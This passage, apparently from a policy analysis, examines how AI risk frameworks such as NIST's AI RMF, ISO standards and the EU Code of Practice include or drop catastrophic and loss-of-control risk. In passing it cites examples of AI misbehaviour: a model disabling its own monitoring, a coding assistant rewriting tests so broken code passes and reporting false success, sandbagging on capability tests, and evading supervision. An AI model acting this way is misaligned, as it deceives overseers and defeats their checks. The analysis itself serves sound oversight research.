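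Britain's AI Security Institute agrees with the alignment researcher. In a letter to Burnham dated the day before the announcement, it wrote that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). It added that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques could make more capable systems safe. So if the first guardrail is read strictly, no developer of advanced models could satisfy it today. Governments would have to stop those developers, wait for better science, or accept something weaker, such as monitoring and an off switch, and the published wording is compatible with all three.

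Burnham made loss of control the main reason for the proposal, so that risk has not dropped out. If it does later, it will probably be when officials need a test for whether a country or company has kept its promise. The institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could make the guardrail much more precise.

Incident reports and outside checks are easier to turn into rules, and a government can want them without believing that AI will ever escape human control. Burnham spoke after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's benefits ministry. The Prime Minister's Office said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. An attack like that gives even a minister who is sceptical about loss of control a good reason to sign.

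The timetable leaves room for the commitments to soften. The Manchester summit is in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026), and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing an AI law at home. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September 2026 all the G20's members had backed an American text that favoured existing regulators over new ones, but still differed widely over oversight and safety. Somebody has to appoint the independent experts and act on their findings. If governments will not create new bodies to do this, they will have to give the job to existing regulators, which may know little about advanced AI.

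### Why wording that wins support causes trouble later

*Implementation and Ambiguity* (1986), by the organisation theorists Vicki Baier, James March and Harald Saetren, traces many policy failures to the way politicians win support. Students of government have often blamed such failures on officials who were incompetent or had interests of their own. In the paper's account, politicians make a proposal vaguer until enough people can back it. Officials then have to work out what it requires, and discover that its supporters never agreed on that. Some supporters may not mind, because they cared more about adopting the policy than about what it did.

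Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), in *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, describe the same bargain from the supporters' side. Each supporter must be able to declare victory, perhaps for a different reason, and wording that allows this leaves the real choice to whoever carries out the policy. Winter (1986), in *How Policy-Making Affects Implementation*, a study of Danish disability pensions, drew on theories of policymaking to hypothesize that implementation is more likely to fail if policymakers left their goals vague and did not think through the alternatives and their consequences.

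Matland argues in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) that the effect of vagueness depends on how much people disagree. If a policy is clear and nobody objects to it, carrying it out is mostly administration. For example, a bank that has to keep its lending model's records for five years needs storage space and a competent clerk. If a policy is clear but people object, the outcome depends on who has the power to enforce or resist it.

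Matland calls the implementation of a vague policy "experimental" when there is little conflict over it, because results vary from place to place depending on who happens to take part. When there is a lot of conflict, he calls implementation "symbolic", and the strongest local coalition decides what the policy means.

Suppose a framework includes an instruction for every organisation to manage "high-impact risks". At a company that develops advanced models, the safety team may want the phrase to cover loss of control, while the product team thinks that would delay a release for no good reason. Matland's model predicts that the stronger team's reading will win. At an insurance company, there may be no disagreement. The person who fills in the risk register has never worried about loss of control, so they list data breaches and unfair pricing, and nobody suggests adding catastrophic risks.

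The model therefore predicts that catastrophic risk will stay on the register in some organizations and drop off it in others. A security chief who takes the risk seriously can use the same loose phrase to include it, and can point to the framework when colleagues complain. Clearer wording would keep the risk on the register at the insurance company, where people only need to know what they are supposed to consider. It might help much less at the developer, where the product team already understands the issue.

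The model has some empirical support. *Implementing Change in an Urban School District* used it to study a 2005 reorganisation of the schools administration in Little Rock, Arkansas. Drawing on interviews and surveys of managers, principals, teachers and staff, it found that the policy's ambiguity and the conflict over it were directly related to how well implementation went, as Matland would expect. But the study covers only one school district, and the staff there experienced the reorganisation directly. With a rare catastrophe, people may never get the experience they would need to learn that their local reading was wrong.

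### Filed under "other"

Precise categories can lose information as well. Forms and classifications usually have a slot for whatever they do not name, such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". In *Residual Categories*, Star (2010) describes using such a slot as discarding information that somebody, often the form's designer, considered irrelevant, useless or out of scope.

Star's main example is the early spread of AIDS. Doctors had known Kaposi's sarcoma as a rare cancer, mostly of elderly men of Jewish or eastern European descent. In the late 1970s it began to appear in younger, otherwise healthy men in San Francisco. One of the first names for the new disease was "gay-related immune deficiency", which did not obviously cover the health workers and recipients of blood transfusions who also had it, and for several years their cases remained unexplained. Officials were also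 slow to recognise, at least in public, that bisexual men were infecting their wives and girlfriends.

Statisticians often decide which things get their own category by counting them. Star quotes the rules of the official classification of occupations in Australia and New Zealand, which had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for occupations with too few people in them. As Star points out, that rule puts "prime minister" in one of these categories, and a similar rule for diseases would hide rare cases of bubonic plague.

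A public health officer wants to hear about the first case of plague. That requires what Star calls event surveillance, as opposed to statistics, where somebody collects many reports and looks for a pattern. In event surveillance, somebody has to decide beforehand that a single report matters and make sure it reaches a person who will recognise it.

The same applies to a company that logs problems with its AI systems. If it creates a category only after 50 similar reports, the first time a model tries to disable its own monitoring will be filed under "other", along with spelling mistakes and replies in the wrong language. Every classification needs an "other" category because no framework could name every danger in advance. Filing a report there is safe enough if a knowledgeable person reads the entries every week. But Star observes that people mostly treat residual categories as a convenience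 that lets them get on with their main problem, so they rarely read what is in them.

### Where a risk can drop out

A risk can be lost at six or more points between a public debate and an organisation's decision. Each loss should leave some evidence.

| Step | How the risk drops out | Evidence of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the text | Drafters omit it, or rely on a general phrase to cover it | People raised it in comments on a draft, and the final text has no place for it |
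| Evidence required | Assessors set it aside because it has never happened or they have no test for it | Their notes show that they accepted other risks on equally thin evidence |
| Choice of tolerance | Managers set no limit for it, or a limit that it could never exceed | No plausible finding about the risk would breach the limit |
| Scoring | The formula puts it below the line for action | The same probability and loss put it above the line under another reasonable formula |
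| Ownership | Nobody takes responsibility, or the person who does has no power | The owner's name is missing, or the owner has no budget and cannot delay a release |
| Decision | Managers receive the assessment and never choose what to do | The minutes record no choice, and the product went ahead on the same terms |

A campaigner who gets a risk into the text of a framework has completed only the first of the six steps, and the risk can still be dropped at any of the others. If a risk had an 80% chance of getting through each step independently, it would have only about a 26% chance of getting through all six. The real steps are not independent, since a chief executive who cares about a risk can keep it from being dropped at several of them.

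An organisation can reasonably leave out a risk that another organisation will assess. For example, a hospital that buys a program to predict sepsis can leave loss of control to the company that developed the underlying model. But a risk can go unassessed if the developer assumes that its customers will assess how they use the model, while the customers assume that the developer has already checked for risks like loss of control. Each organisation's file may look sensible, and only somebody who can read both would see that nobody is responsible for the risk.

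A risk is also not lost when an organisation decides to accept it. Suppose a board records that it estimates the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, explains why, and accepts the risk. Its critics may think the estimate is absurd, but they know who made it and what to dispute. If the board had recorded nothing about the risk, they could not tell whether it had judged the risk to be tiny or had never considered it.

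NIST lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance, so a firm could set its limit at "no more than two customer complaints a month", and a catastrophe could occur without breaching that limit.

### How the meaning of "risk" changes the ranking

Scoring is the easiest step to examine because it involves arithmetic. Suppose a firm's AI system presents two dangers. One is a privacy leak, which has a 50% chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 million. The other is a catastrophe, which has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost society $10 billion, only a tenth of the damage that counted as catastrophic in MIT's survey of experts.

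The firm uses a five-by-five risk matrix, a common chart on which staff rate each danger's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. They could also calculate the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost. Assume that the firm bears the whole cost of the leak, but that it can lose only $200 million in a catastrophe because it would then be bankrupt.

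| Meaning of "risk" | Privacy leak | Catastrophe | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the matrix | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Leak |
| Expected yearly loss to society | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million | 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million | Catastrophe |
| Expected yearly loss to the firm | 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million | 0.1% × $200 million = $0.2 million | Leak |

The catastrophe is 20 times as large a risk as the leak if "risk" means expected loss to society, but less than half as large if it means expected loss to the firm. Both rows use the same facts. A lawyer protecting the company and a campaigner protecting the public could therefore agree on every probability and cost, and both promise to "address the largest risks first", but the lawyer would start with the leak and the campaigner with the catastrophe.

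If the catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected loss to society would rise to $100 million a year. The firm's expected loss and the matrix score would not change, because the firm has no more money to lose and 5 is already the highest severity on the matrix. No danger with a likelihood of 1 can score more than 5, so the leak would still rank above a catastrophe that ended civilisation.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this loss of detail "range compression", meaning that very different risks get the same rating. By Cox's analysis, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example in which a matrix associated with an American military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the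 wrong order.

Risk matrices do worst when the more severe dangers are also the rarer ones. Cox shows that they can then be "worse than useless", because a manager who relied on one would do worse than one who chose at random. An AI risk register might well follow this pattern, since it could include both daily wrong answers and a possible disaster. These mathematical results show what can happen, but Cox noted in 2008 that there was little rigorous research on whether matrices improved real decisions.

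Multiplying the ratings is part of the problem in the firm's case. The ratings only show an order, so a severity of 4 does not mean twice the damage of a severity of 2. If each step up a scale stood for a tenfold increase, the staff should add the ratings, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But even addition would only produce a tie, with 4 + 2 for the leak and 1 + 5 for the catastrophe. This is because the catastrophe costs 10,000 times as much as the leak and the leak is 500 times as likely, but each difference takes up three steps on its scale.

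The scores also depend on judgement. Someone at a large company might consider a 50% chance middling and $1 million trivial, and so score the leak at 3 × 1 = 3. The catastrophe, which scores 5, would then rank first. Cox warns that two users can give the same risks opposite ratings, which is why any matrix needs a careful explanation of the judgements behind it. A firm can partly protect itself by sending every danger with a severity of 5 to its board, whatever the total score.

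The ranking also depends on the 0.1% figure. If the annual chance of the catastrophe were below 1 in 20,000, its expected cost to society would be less than $0.5 million, and the leak would rank first on that measure too. Some people also reject expected loss as a guide to irreversible disasters and would pay more than the average loss to avoid one. A precise definition of risk won't settle whether the probability is right or whether expected loss is the right measure, but it lets people see which of the two they disagree about.

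### Is ambiguity really the cause?

A risk can disappear from a register for reasons unrelated to its wording. Suppose the same firm has a policy of buying any safeguard that costs less than the risk it removes. Monitoring that costs $3 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe, saving society an expected $5 million a year but the firm only $0.1 million. The firm doesn't buy the monitoring, and there are several possible explanations.

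The policy was ambiguous, and the staff took "risk" to mean loss to the firm. On that reading, the safeguard costs 30 times what it saves, so they followed the policy correctly by not buying it. Once somebody tells them that the policy means loss to society, they buy the safeguard, although their beliefs and interests haven't changed.

**Incentives.** Everyone knows that the policy refers to losses to society, but the executives don't want to spend $3 million on a safeguard that would save other people money. A better definition won't change their minds. The threat of lawsuits might not either, because a firm with $200 million can't pay $10 billion in damages. A law requiring the safeguard, or compulsory insurance against the full loss, would have more effect.

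Suppose the monitoring costs $8 million a year instead of $3 million. It would then cost more than it is expected to save society, and somebody who understood the risk and cared about the public could turn it down without having overlooked anything. They might look for a cheaper safeguard instead.

In a case of honest disbelief, the staff think the chance of the catastrophe is below 0.06% a year. At that level, the $3 million safeguard saves society less than it costs. Evidence might change their minds. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment said a demonstration would change theirs. Disbelief can be hard to tell from self-interest, because a low estimate is convenient for the firm. One clue would be whether the staff give the same estimate in an anonymous forecast that doesn't affect any budget.

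In practice the causes combine. The executives may prefer the reading that costs less to follow, and the loose wording lets them adopt it without breaking a promise. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that companies and investors keep "AI" and "safety" ambiguous because they profit from it. On this view, a company can use the word "safety" to distinguish its product for investors, reassure the public about its military contracts, and attract people who fear extinction. The paper also argues that critics who spend their time on definitions help the industry, because they overlook who is gaining money and power.

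This is a serious alternative to the idea that ambiguity itself causes the loss. If powerful firms chose the vague word, they may well find a way around an exact one. But Vertesi and colleagues rely on theory and illustrative examples, and do not compare firms under vague and precise rules. Their account is also difficult to test, because they interpret both the industry's former hostility to regulation and its later requests for it as pursuing the same interests. That leaves little a company could do to prove them wrong. And because they see much of the talk about existential risk as a distraction, they would probably regret its disappearance from a framework less than a safety researcher would.

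A direct test would give comparable firms the same policy and the option to buy the same $3 million safeguard, but tell only half of them that "risk" means loss to society. If more firms in that half bought the safeguard, the wording mattered. But a firm could accept the definition and still avoid the expense by lowering its estimate of the catastrophe's annual probability from 0.1% to 0.05%. The safeguard would then save society only $2.5 million, less than it costs, and nobody could easily prove the new estimate wrong.

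## What do the NIST and ISO frameworks say about catastrophic risk?

A critic who wanted to challenge a firm's convenient estimate would probably start with the framework the firm claims to follow. If the framework set a definite limit, the critic could ask the firm to show that it had stayed within it. The NIST and ISO frameworks offer less help than that, although NIST's AI RMF contains one startling sentence about catastrophe.

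### When should development stop?

*Framing Risk* (2023), the chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that defines risk, says that when a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, organisations should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner" until they can manage the risks well enough. It gives three examples: serious harm is about to happen, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% could quote this passage and demand that every leading developer stop work.

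But NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance in the same chapter. It says organisations should follow any laws and industry rules that apply, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where none exist.

The two passages are compatible if the stopping rule limits that freedom. A company may then choose how much ordinary risk to accept, but may never accept a catastrophic one. Alternatively, NIST may only be giving examples of what a company might find unacceptable, in which case a company willing to accept catastrophic risk can carry on. The first reading fits the wording better, because NIST lists catastrophic risk as unacceptable without making that depend on the organisation's judgement. On either reading, the company itself decides whether a catastrophic risk is present.

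People could easily disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is present. Suppose a test shows that a model can give useful help with making a pathogen. A biosecurity researcher might consider the risk present as soon as the model has the capability. A product manager might think there is no risk until somebody gets past the model's safeguards, and a lawyer might want evidence that somebody has tried. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but the chapter gives no threshold for either for catastrophic risk.

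NIST's sentence gives no probability above which a catastrophic risk counts as present, so a sceptic and a concerned person can both endorse it and expect opposite things to follow from it. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. If NIST had set a threshold of 1 in 1,000, both would have had to conclude that the risk was present. With a threshold of 1 in 100, only the concerned participant would have. These forecasts covered all AI systems for most of a century, so an estimate for any one product would be far lower.

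The numbered items in the core of NIST's framework don't specify who decides. Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented", and under Manage 1.1 "a determination is made" about whether development or deployment should proceed. A company can therefore leave these decisions to its board, a safety committee or a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

Under the NIST framework, harm includes damage to individuals, communities, society and the planet, but an organisation sets its risk tolerance in light of its own objectives. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would bankrupt a firm, the firm would choose the tolerance, while other people would bear 98% of the loss.

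NIST acknowledges some of these problems. It says that a risk that can't be measured isn't necessarily high or low, so a company cannot treat the lack of a test as proof of safety. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be much use where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. Catastrophic risk is probably one such case. But these warnings and the stopping rule are in an explanatory chapter, so a company that copies only the numbered subcategories into a spreadsheet will miss them.

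### How catastrophe got into the text

NIST was more specific about the causes of catastrophe when it began work on its framework. In a 2021 concept paper, which Barrett and colleagues quote, it wrote that work on catastrophic risks should consider low-probability, high-consequence effects and the "alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". At the end of the same paragraph, NIST said it aimed to produce actionable guidance that organisations could broadly adopt.

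The published chapter is stronger than the concept paper's sentence in one way, because it tells organisations to stop. But it has no equivalent of the phrase about alignment. An engineer who worries about misalignment can still include it under "catastrophic risks", but the chapter won't introduce the idea to a colleague who has never heard of it.

Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, had drafted detailed guidance on catastrophic risk for NIST to use, because they assumed the agency lacked the resources to write it. They included only proposals they thought NIST and the framework's main users would accept. Each had to be clear, avoid unreasonable costs and fit the systems large organisations already use to track risks. An auditor also had to be able to check at least that an organisation had followed the practice, even if nobody could measure the risk itself.

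For example, they based their scale for rating the size of an impact on a table from NIST's information security guidance. They widened "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences, so a risk manager could rate a catastrophe on a familiar form. They also proposed guidance on foreseeable misuse, human rights and incident reporting, which made the package relevant to people with concerns other than extinction.

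Barrett and colleagues left misalignment out of their recommendations for version 1.0. They listed the measurement of "objectives specification", meaning how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals, among their ideas for later versions or supplements, along with a system's potential to improve itself. Their introduction warns that AI systems could become harder to control as they grow more capable, but they recommended for that version only what organisations could use at once. This rule favoured dangers that fit an existing form over misalignment.

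After NIST published the framework, Barrett and colleagues wrote that it helpfully prompted users to consider risks to society as a whole, but treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

In July 2024, NIST added more detail in a companion document on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), lists twelve risks that this technology creates or makes worse.

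| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
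| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power that models need |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement, and treating a system as human |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including large-scale disinformation |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
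| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data and components from suppliers that nobody has traced or vetted properly |

The first entry plainly includes catastrophes. Others could too, for instance if hackers used a model to shut down a country's power supply. The first entry's draft title was "CBRN Information", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in a June comment, and NIST widened it to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" in the final version. The longer title fits NIST's warning about specialised biological and chemical design tools, which might help somebody invent a new harmful agent as well as look up a known one.

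None of the twelve definitions covers a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The closest-sounding one, "human-AI configuration", covers people misjudging a system or relying on it too much. If a coding assistant rewrote the tests so that a broken program passed, the company using it might file the incident under confabulation, because the assistant reported a success that had not happened. That category would not cover the assistant's attempt to get around the tests.

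The working group that advised NIST on the profile also had a limited remit, concentrating on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. NIST's suggested actions mostly address those four subjects, so a risk that needed a different kind of response was less likely to get its own action.

### Why "speculative" risks are missing

NIST says it focused on risks that had an existing base of empirical evidence when it wrote the profile, and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". A researcher who fears that a future system will escape human control can therefore see that NIST left that danger out, and why.

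NIST may not have applied the same test to weapons. Its section on them begins "In the future". NIST reports studies in which language models gave only minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. It adds that making and using such a weapon still takes expertise and equipment, and that existing tools lack some of the capabilities it describes. So NIST excluded some potentially catastrophic dangers for lack of evidence but included this one, although the evidence at the time was mostly reassuring.

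NIST could reply that a risk can have an evidence base without evidence of harm. Researchers had run experiments on biological attacks, and a company could repeat them with each new model. It is harder to design an experiment on losing control of a system that nobody has built. Governments also have long experience of weapons programmes, which may have made AI misuse seem less speculative than loss of control. These are respectable reasons, but they favour risks that somebody already knows how to test for, which are not necessarily the largest.

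Budish (2021) described this kind of choice in *AI's Risky Business* before either NIST document existed. About a third of 35 prominent sets of AI principles used the idea of risk, but Budish found no agreed definition of it. Some people use "risk" to mean what they can calculate, while others mean something that the people affected have to judge together, using evidence that may not be numerical. Budish argues that the choice between these approaches determines which harms and experts count, and that policymakers should make it deliberately.

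Budish prefers the second approach and welcomes its ambiguity. This complicates the idea that precise wording keeps catastrophic risk from being overlooked. A rule that covered only risks with a known probability would be clear, but it would exclude most of what worries safety researchers. A looser discussion would include those risks but might not produce agreement on a limit.

NIST left room to revisit the question. It wrote that future versions would add risks as empirical evidence pointed to them, but did not say how much evidence would be enough or when it would look again. Under Measure 3.2 of the original framework, organisations also consider ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. A company that starts from the framework's core can therefore include loss of control under that measure, but nothing in the profile's list of twelve risks would prompt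 a company to consider it.

### What the Berkeley researchers added

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) fills many of these gaps. The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models. It keeps NIST's four functions and numbered subcategories so that a company already using the NIST framework can add the profile's guidance to it.

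They also moved NIST's stopping rule from an explanatory chapter to Map 1.5, the numbered item on risk tolerance, which somebody has to complete. There they quote it as an example of how to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. This adopts the stricter of the two readings, in which a company can choose its own risk tolerance except for catastrophic risks.

| Question | NIST | Berkeley profile |
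|---|---|---|
| When should work stop? | Where catastrophic risks are present, but organisations set their own tolerance | At thresholds that the developer sets and takes into account in each major decision to proceed |
| Who should assess a risk? | Everyone involved shares responsibility | Any organisation with enough information or ability to act, or substantially more than the others |
| What if nobody can measure it? | Document it and consider ways to track it | Track it if it is important |
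| Is loss of control on the list? | Not in the generative AI profile | Yes, as a factor in severe or catastrophic harm |

The answer about responsibility covers cases where a developer and its customers each assume the other has checked. A hospital cannot find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but the model's developer might, so Barrett and colleagues would give that job to the developer. They also added "sandbagging" to the 2025 version, which is when a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous capabilities. This would make a dangerous model look safe.

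Their list of factors in severe or catastrophic harm should appeal to both ethics and safety researchers, because each would find their main concern named there and wouldn't have to read it into the term "high-impact". The list includes correlated bias and discrimination, damage to democratic processes, weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of understanding and control. "Correlated" means that the same fault appears in many places at once. For example, if most large employers used the same hiring model, a single bias could shut a group of people out of a whole profession.

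Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices, and publish much of that record. Outsiders could then tell whether a developer had accepted a risk or overlooked it.

The Berkeley profile has no more legal force than NIST's documents, and probably less prestige. A company can truthfully tell its customers that it follows NIST's framework without ever opening the longer profile. Under the profile, developers also still set their own thresholds. But the profile shows that a general framework can include loss of control and assign work on it without first settling how likely it is. It is unclear whether all companies would have accepted such a text from NIST.

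### The revision

NIST is now revising the framework, for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. According to a notice at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the AI Action Plan ordered the removal of references to misinformation, among other things, in 2025. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan in a March slide presentation. NIST's page for the framework lists no new draft.

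Catastrophic risk is not on the list of things to remove, so the stopping rule may well survive, but the deletions could still affect it. The Berkeley researchers say that damage to societal trust and democratic processes can be catastrophic, and they give mass manipulation through AI-generated misinformation as an example of society-scale harm. In MIT's survey of experts, the collapse of democratic norms also counted as a catastrophe. If NIST removes references to misinformation, a company will have less reason to consider whether misinformation could lead to catastrophe, even if the word "catastrophic" stays.

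In another order, on 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

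"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but under the order it also covers a program that sorts job applications. If NIST uses the word this way in the revised framework, a researcher who wants a rule for systems more capable than people will need another term for those systems. The president imposed the new meaning. It did not emerge from groups adapting a shared word to their own work, so it is more like the colonial weights and measures than the museum's map of California.

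NIST has meanwhile addressed some of the missing topics elsewhere. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announces a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", the last of which could include misaligned behaviour. Incident management mostly starts after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first incident is irreversible. But reports of smaller incidents could provide the empirical evidence that NIST said it needed before adding risks to the generative AI profile.

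### Risk to whose objectives?

The ISO frameworks use a different concept of risk. Barrett and colleagues explain that in ISO 31000 and related standards, risk can mean a possible departure from an organisation's objectives or expectations, for better or worse. In this sense, a product that sells twice as well as planned is a risk, and so is one that injures its users.

The definition is exact, but each user has to supply the objectives. A company whose only objective was profit would count the losses from a catastrophe only up to its own bankruptcy, while one that also aimed to protect the public would count all of them. An auditor could find that both had followed the same procedure correctly.

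Researchers at the European Commission have criticised the ISO standards on this ground, because the EU's AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring program rejects qualified applicants with disabilities but fills vacancies quickly, and nobody sues, the employer may see no threat to its objectives, but the harm to the applicants still matters under the Act.

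ISO/IEC 42001 partly makes up for this. It requires a separate impact assessment for systems that could greatly affect individuals, groups or society (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*), so a certified company should have looked beyond its own losses. It also contains 38 controls (specific measures such as policies and checks) under nine objectives. But as Dhiman points out, the standard governs the organisation's processes and leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The NIST framework likewise calls for a decision about risk without specifying what it should be.

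A definition based on people's health and safety would make it harder to ignore losses that fall on outsiders, but it would not settle whether to count a danger that has never materialised. A lawyer could fully agree with the criticism of ISO and still leave loss of control out of an assessment. The Act classes a system as "high-risk" largely by whether its intended purpose appears on a list, which includes employment, credit and policing, rather than simply by the harm it might do. A catastrophe might come from a model with no particular purpose, and the EU deals with such models under separate rules.

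### What counting documents can show

Many AI risks have already been named. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 classifications of AI risk now exist, and that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, contains more than 1,700 risks. NIST's list of twelve is a small selection and reflects a choice about which risks to include.

In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) looked for subjects shared by 13 official documents that the EU, the United Nations, the OECD and similar bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher labelled the important concepts in six of the documents by hand, and the team used software to find clusters of related words in all 13. The two methods together produced 157 concepts.

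Such a count is good at finding shared vocabulary but is much weaker evidence of shared meaning. Two documents can both be labeled "safety" when one is about medical errors and the other is about controlling superhuman systems. The team reduced this problem by rereading the original texts to interpret its results. The sample also limits what anyone can conclude about the NIST and ISO frameworks, since none of the 13 documents came from either organization and eight came from EU bodies.

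Companies face the same problem with "crosswalks", tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another. Dhiman warns that these can make the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act look interchangeable. A compliance officer might see "risk assessment" in all three columns and file one document for all of them. But the document might assess risk to the company's objectives when the law requires an assessment of risk to applicants, and the table would not show the mismatch.

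Reading the texts cannot show what organisations do. A company can copy the stopping rule into its policy and never ask whether a catastrophic risk is present, while a company without the rule might employ an engineer who insists on asking. A researcher would need meeting minutes, test results and interviews to tell them apart.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the audit firm Eticas, give an example of how much a result can depend on the test. They traced one risk, the leaking of personal data, through seven frameworks that call for some control over it. They then used published results for an early version of GPT-4 to see how often it revealed an email address that somebody had entered. When the prompt contained no examples of a model giving an address away, GPT-4 never did so. With one example, it revealed the address in 51% of trials, and with three, in 84%. A company that ran only the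 test without examples could report a perfect score against all seven frameworks.

Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its scoring rules private, so readers can check this example but not the whole method. Its way of recording missing tests would still be useful for catastrophic risk. When Eticas has listed a way for data to leak but has no test for it yet, the entry stays in the file with the test visibly blank. NIST's profile leaves out risks that lack enough evidence, so a company can fill in every line without noticing that anything is missing.

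## What happens when a framework names catastrophic risk?

Some frameworks require companies to address loss of control. Every developer that signs the European Union's code of practice must assess that risk, and California law defines a catastrophe by a set number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. If loose wording causes catastrophic risk to be left out, these more specific texts should include it more reliably than NIST's does. They did at the drafting stage, when discrimination was the risk that lost its place in the European code.

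### Which risks Europe made compulsory

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these as risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risks must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition lets a civil rights lawyer cite "fundamental rights" and a safety researcher cite "high-impact capabilities", but the code's drafters had to turn it into a list that a company could work through.

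The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed six main risks. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* identifies them as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

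The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list of risks to five. Automated AI research became an example under "loss of human oversight", alongside models that deceive people or evade supervision. Discrimination stayed, but only if it was large-scale, illegal and caused by the model's own tendencies rather than deliberate misuse. Privacy violations, surveillance and sexual images of children went on a second list, which companies only had to consider.

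The drafters published the considerations behind their choice of risks. Some make catastrophic risks more likely to be included, such as whether the harm would come quickly, be hard to reverse, or need only a few people to cause it. Others are practical, such as whether a model's developer is in a position to assess the risk. Another is whether methods of assessment "exist or can reasonably be developed". Under this wording, a risk could qualify before anyone had a good test for it, which NIST's rule for its generative AI profile did not allow. The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks that scientists could not yet fully assess.

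The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to the list of optional risks, which already included privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* names the four risks that remained compulsory. Developers must always assess the same four under the final code of July 2025.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
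| Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Discrimination | Listed | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Companies look for it and decide whether it is systemic |
| Privacy violations | No entry of its own | To be considered | Optional | Companies look for them and decide whether they are systemic |

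### Why discrimination became optional

CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a joint letter to the European Commission from campaign groups and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. It sets out the drafters' three reasons for the change in order to rebut them.

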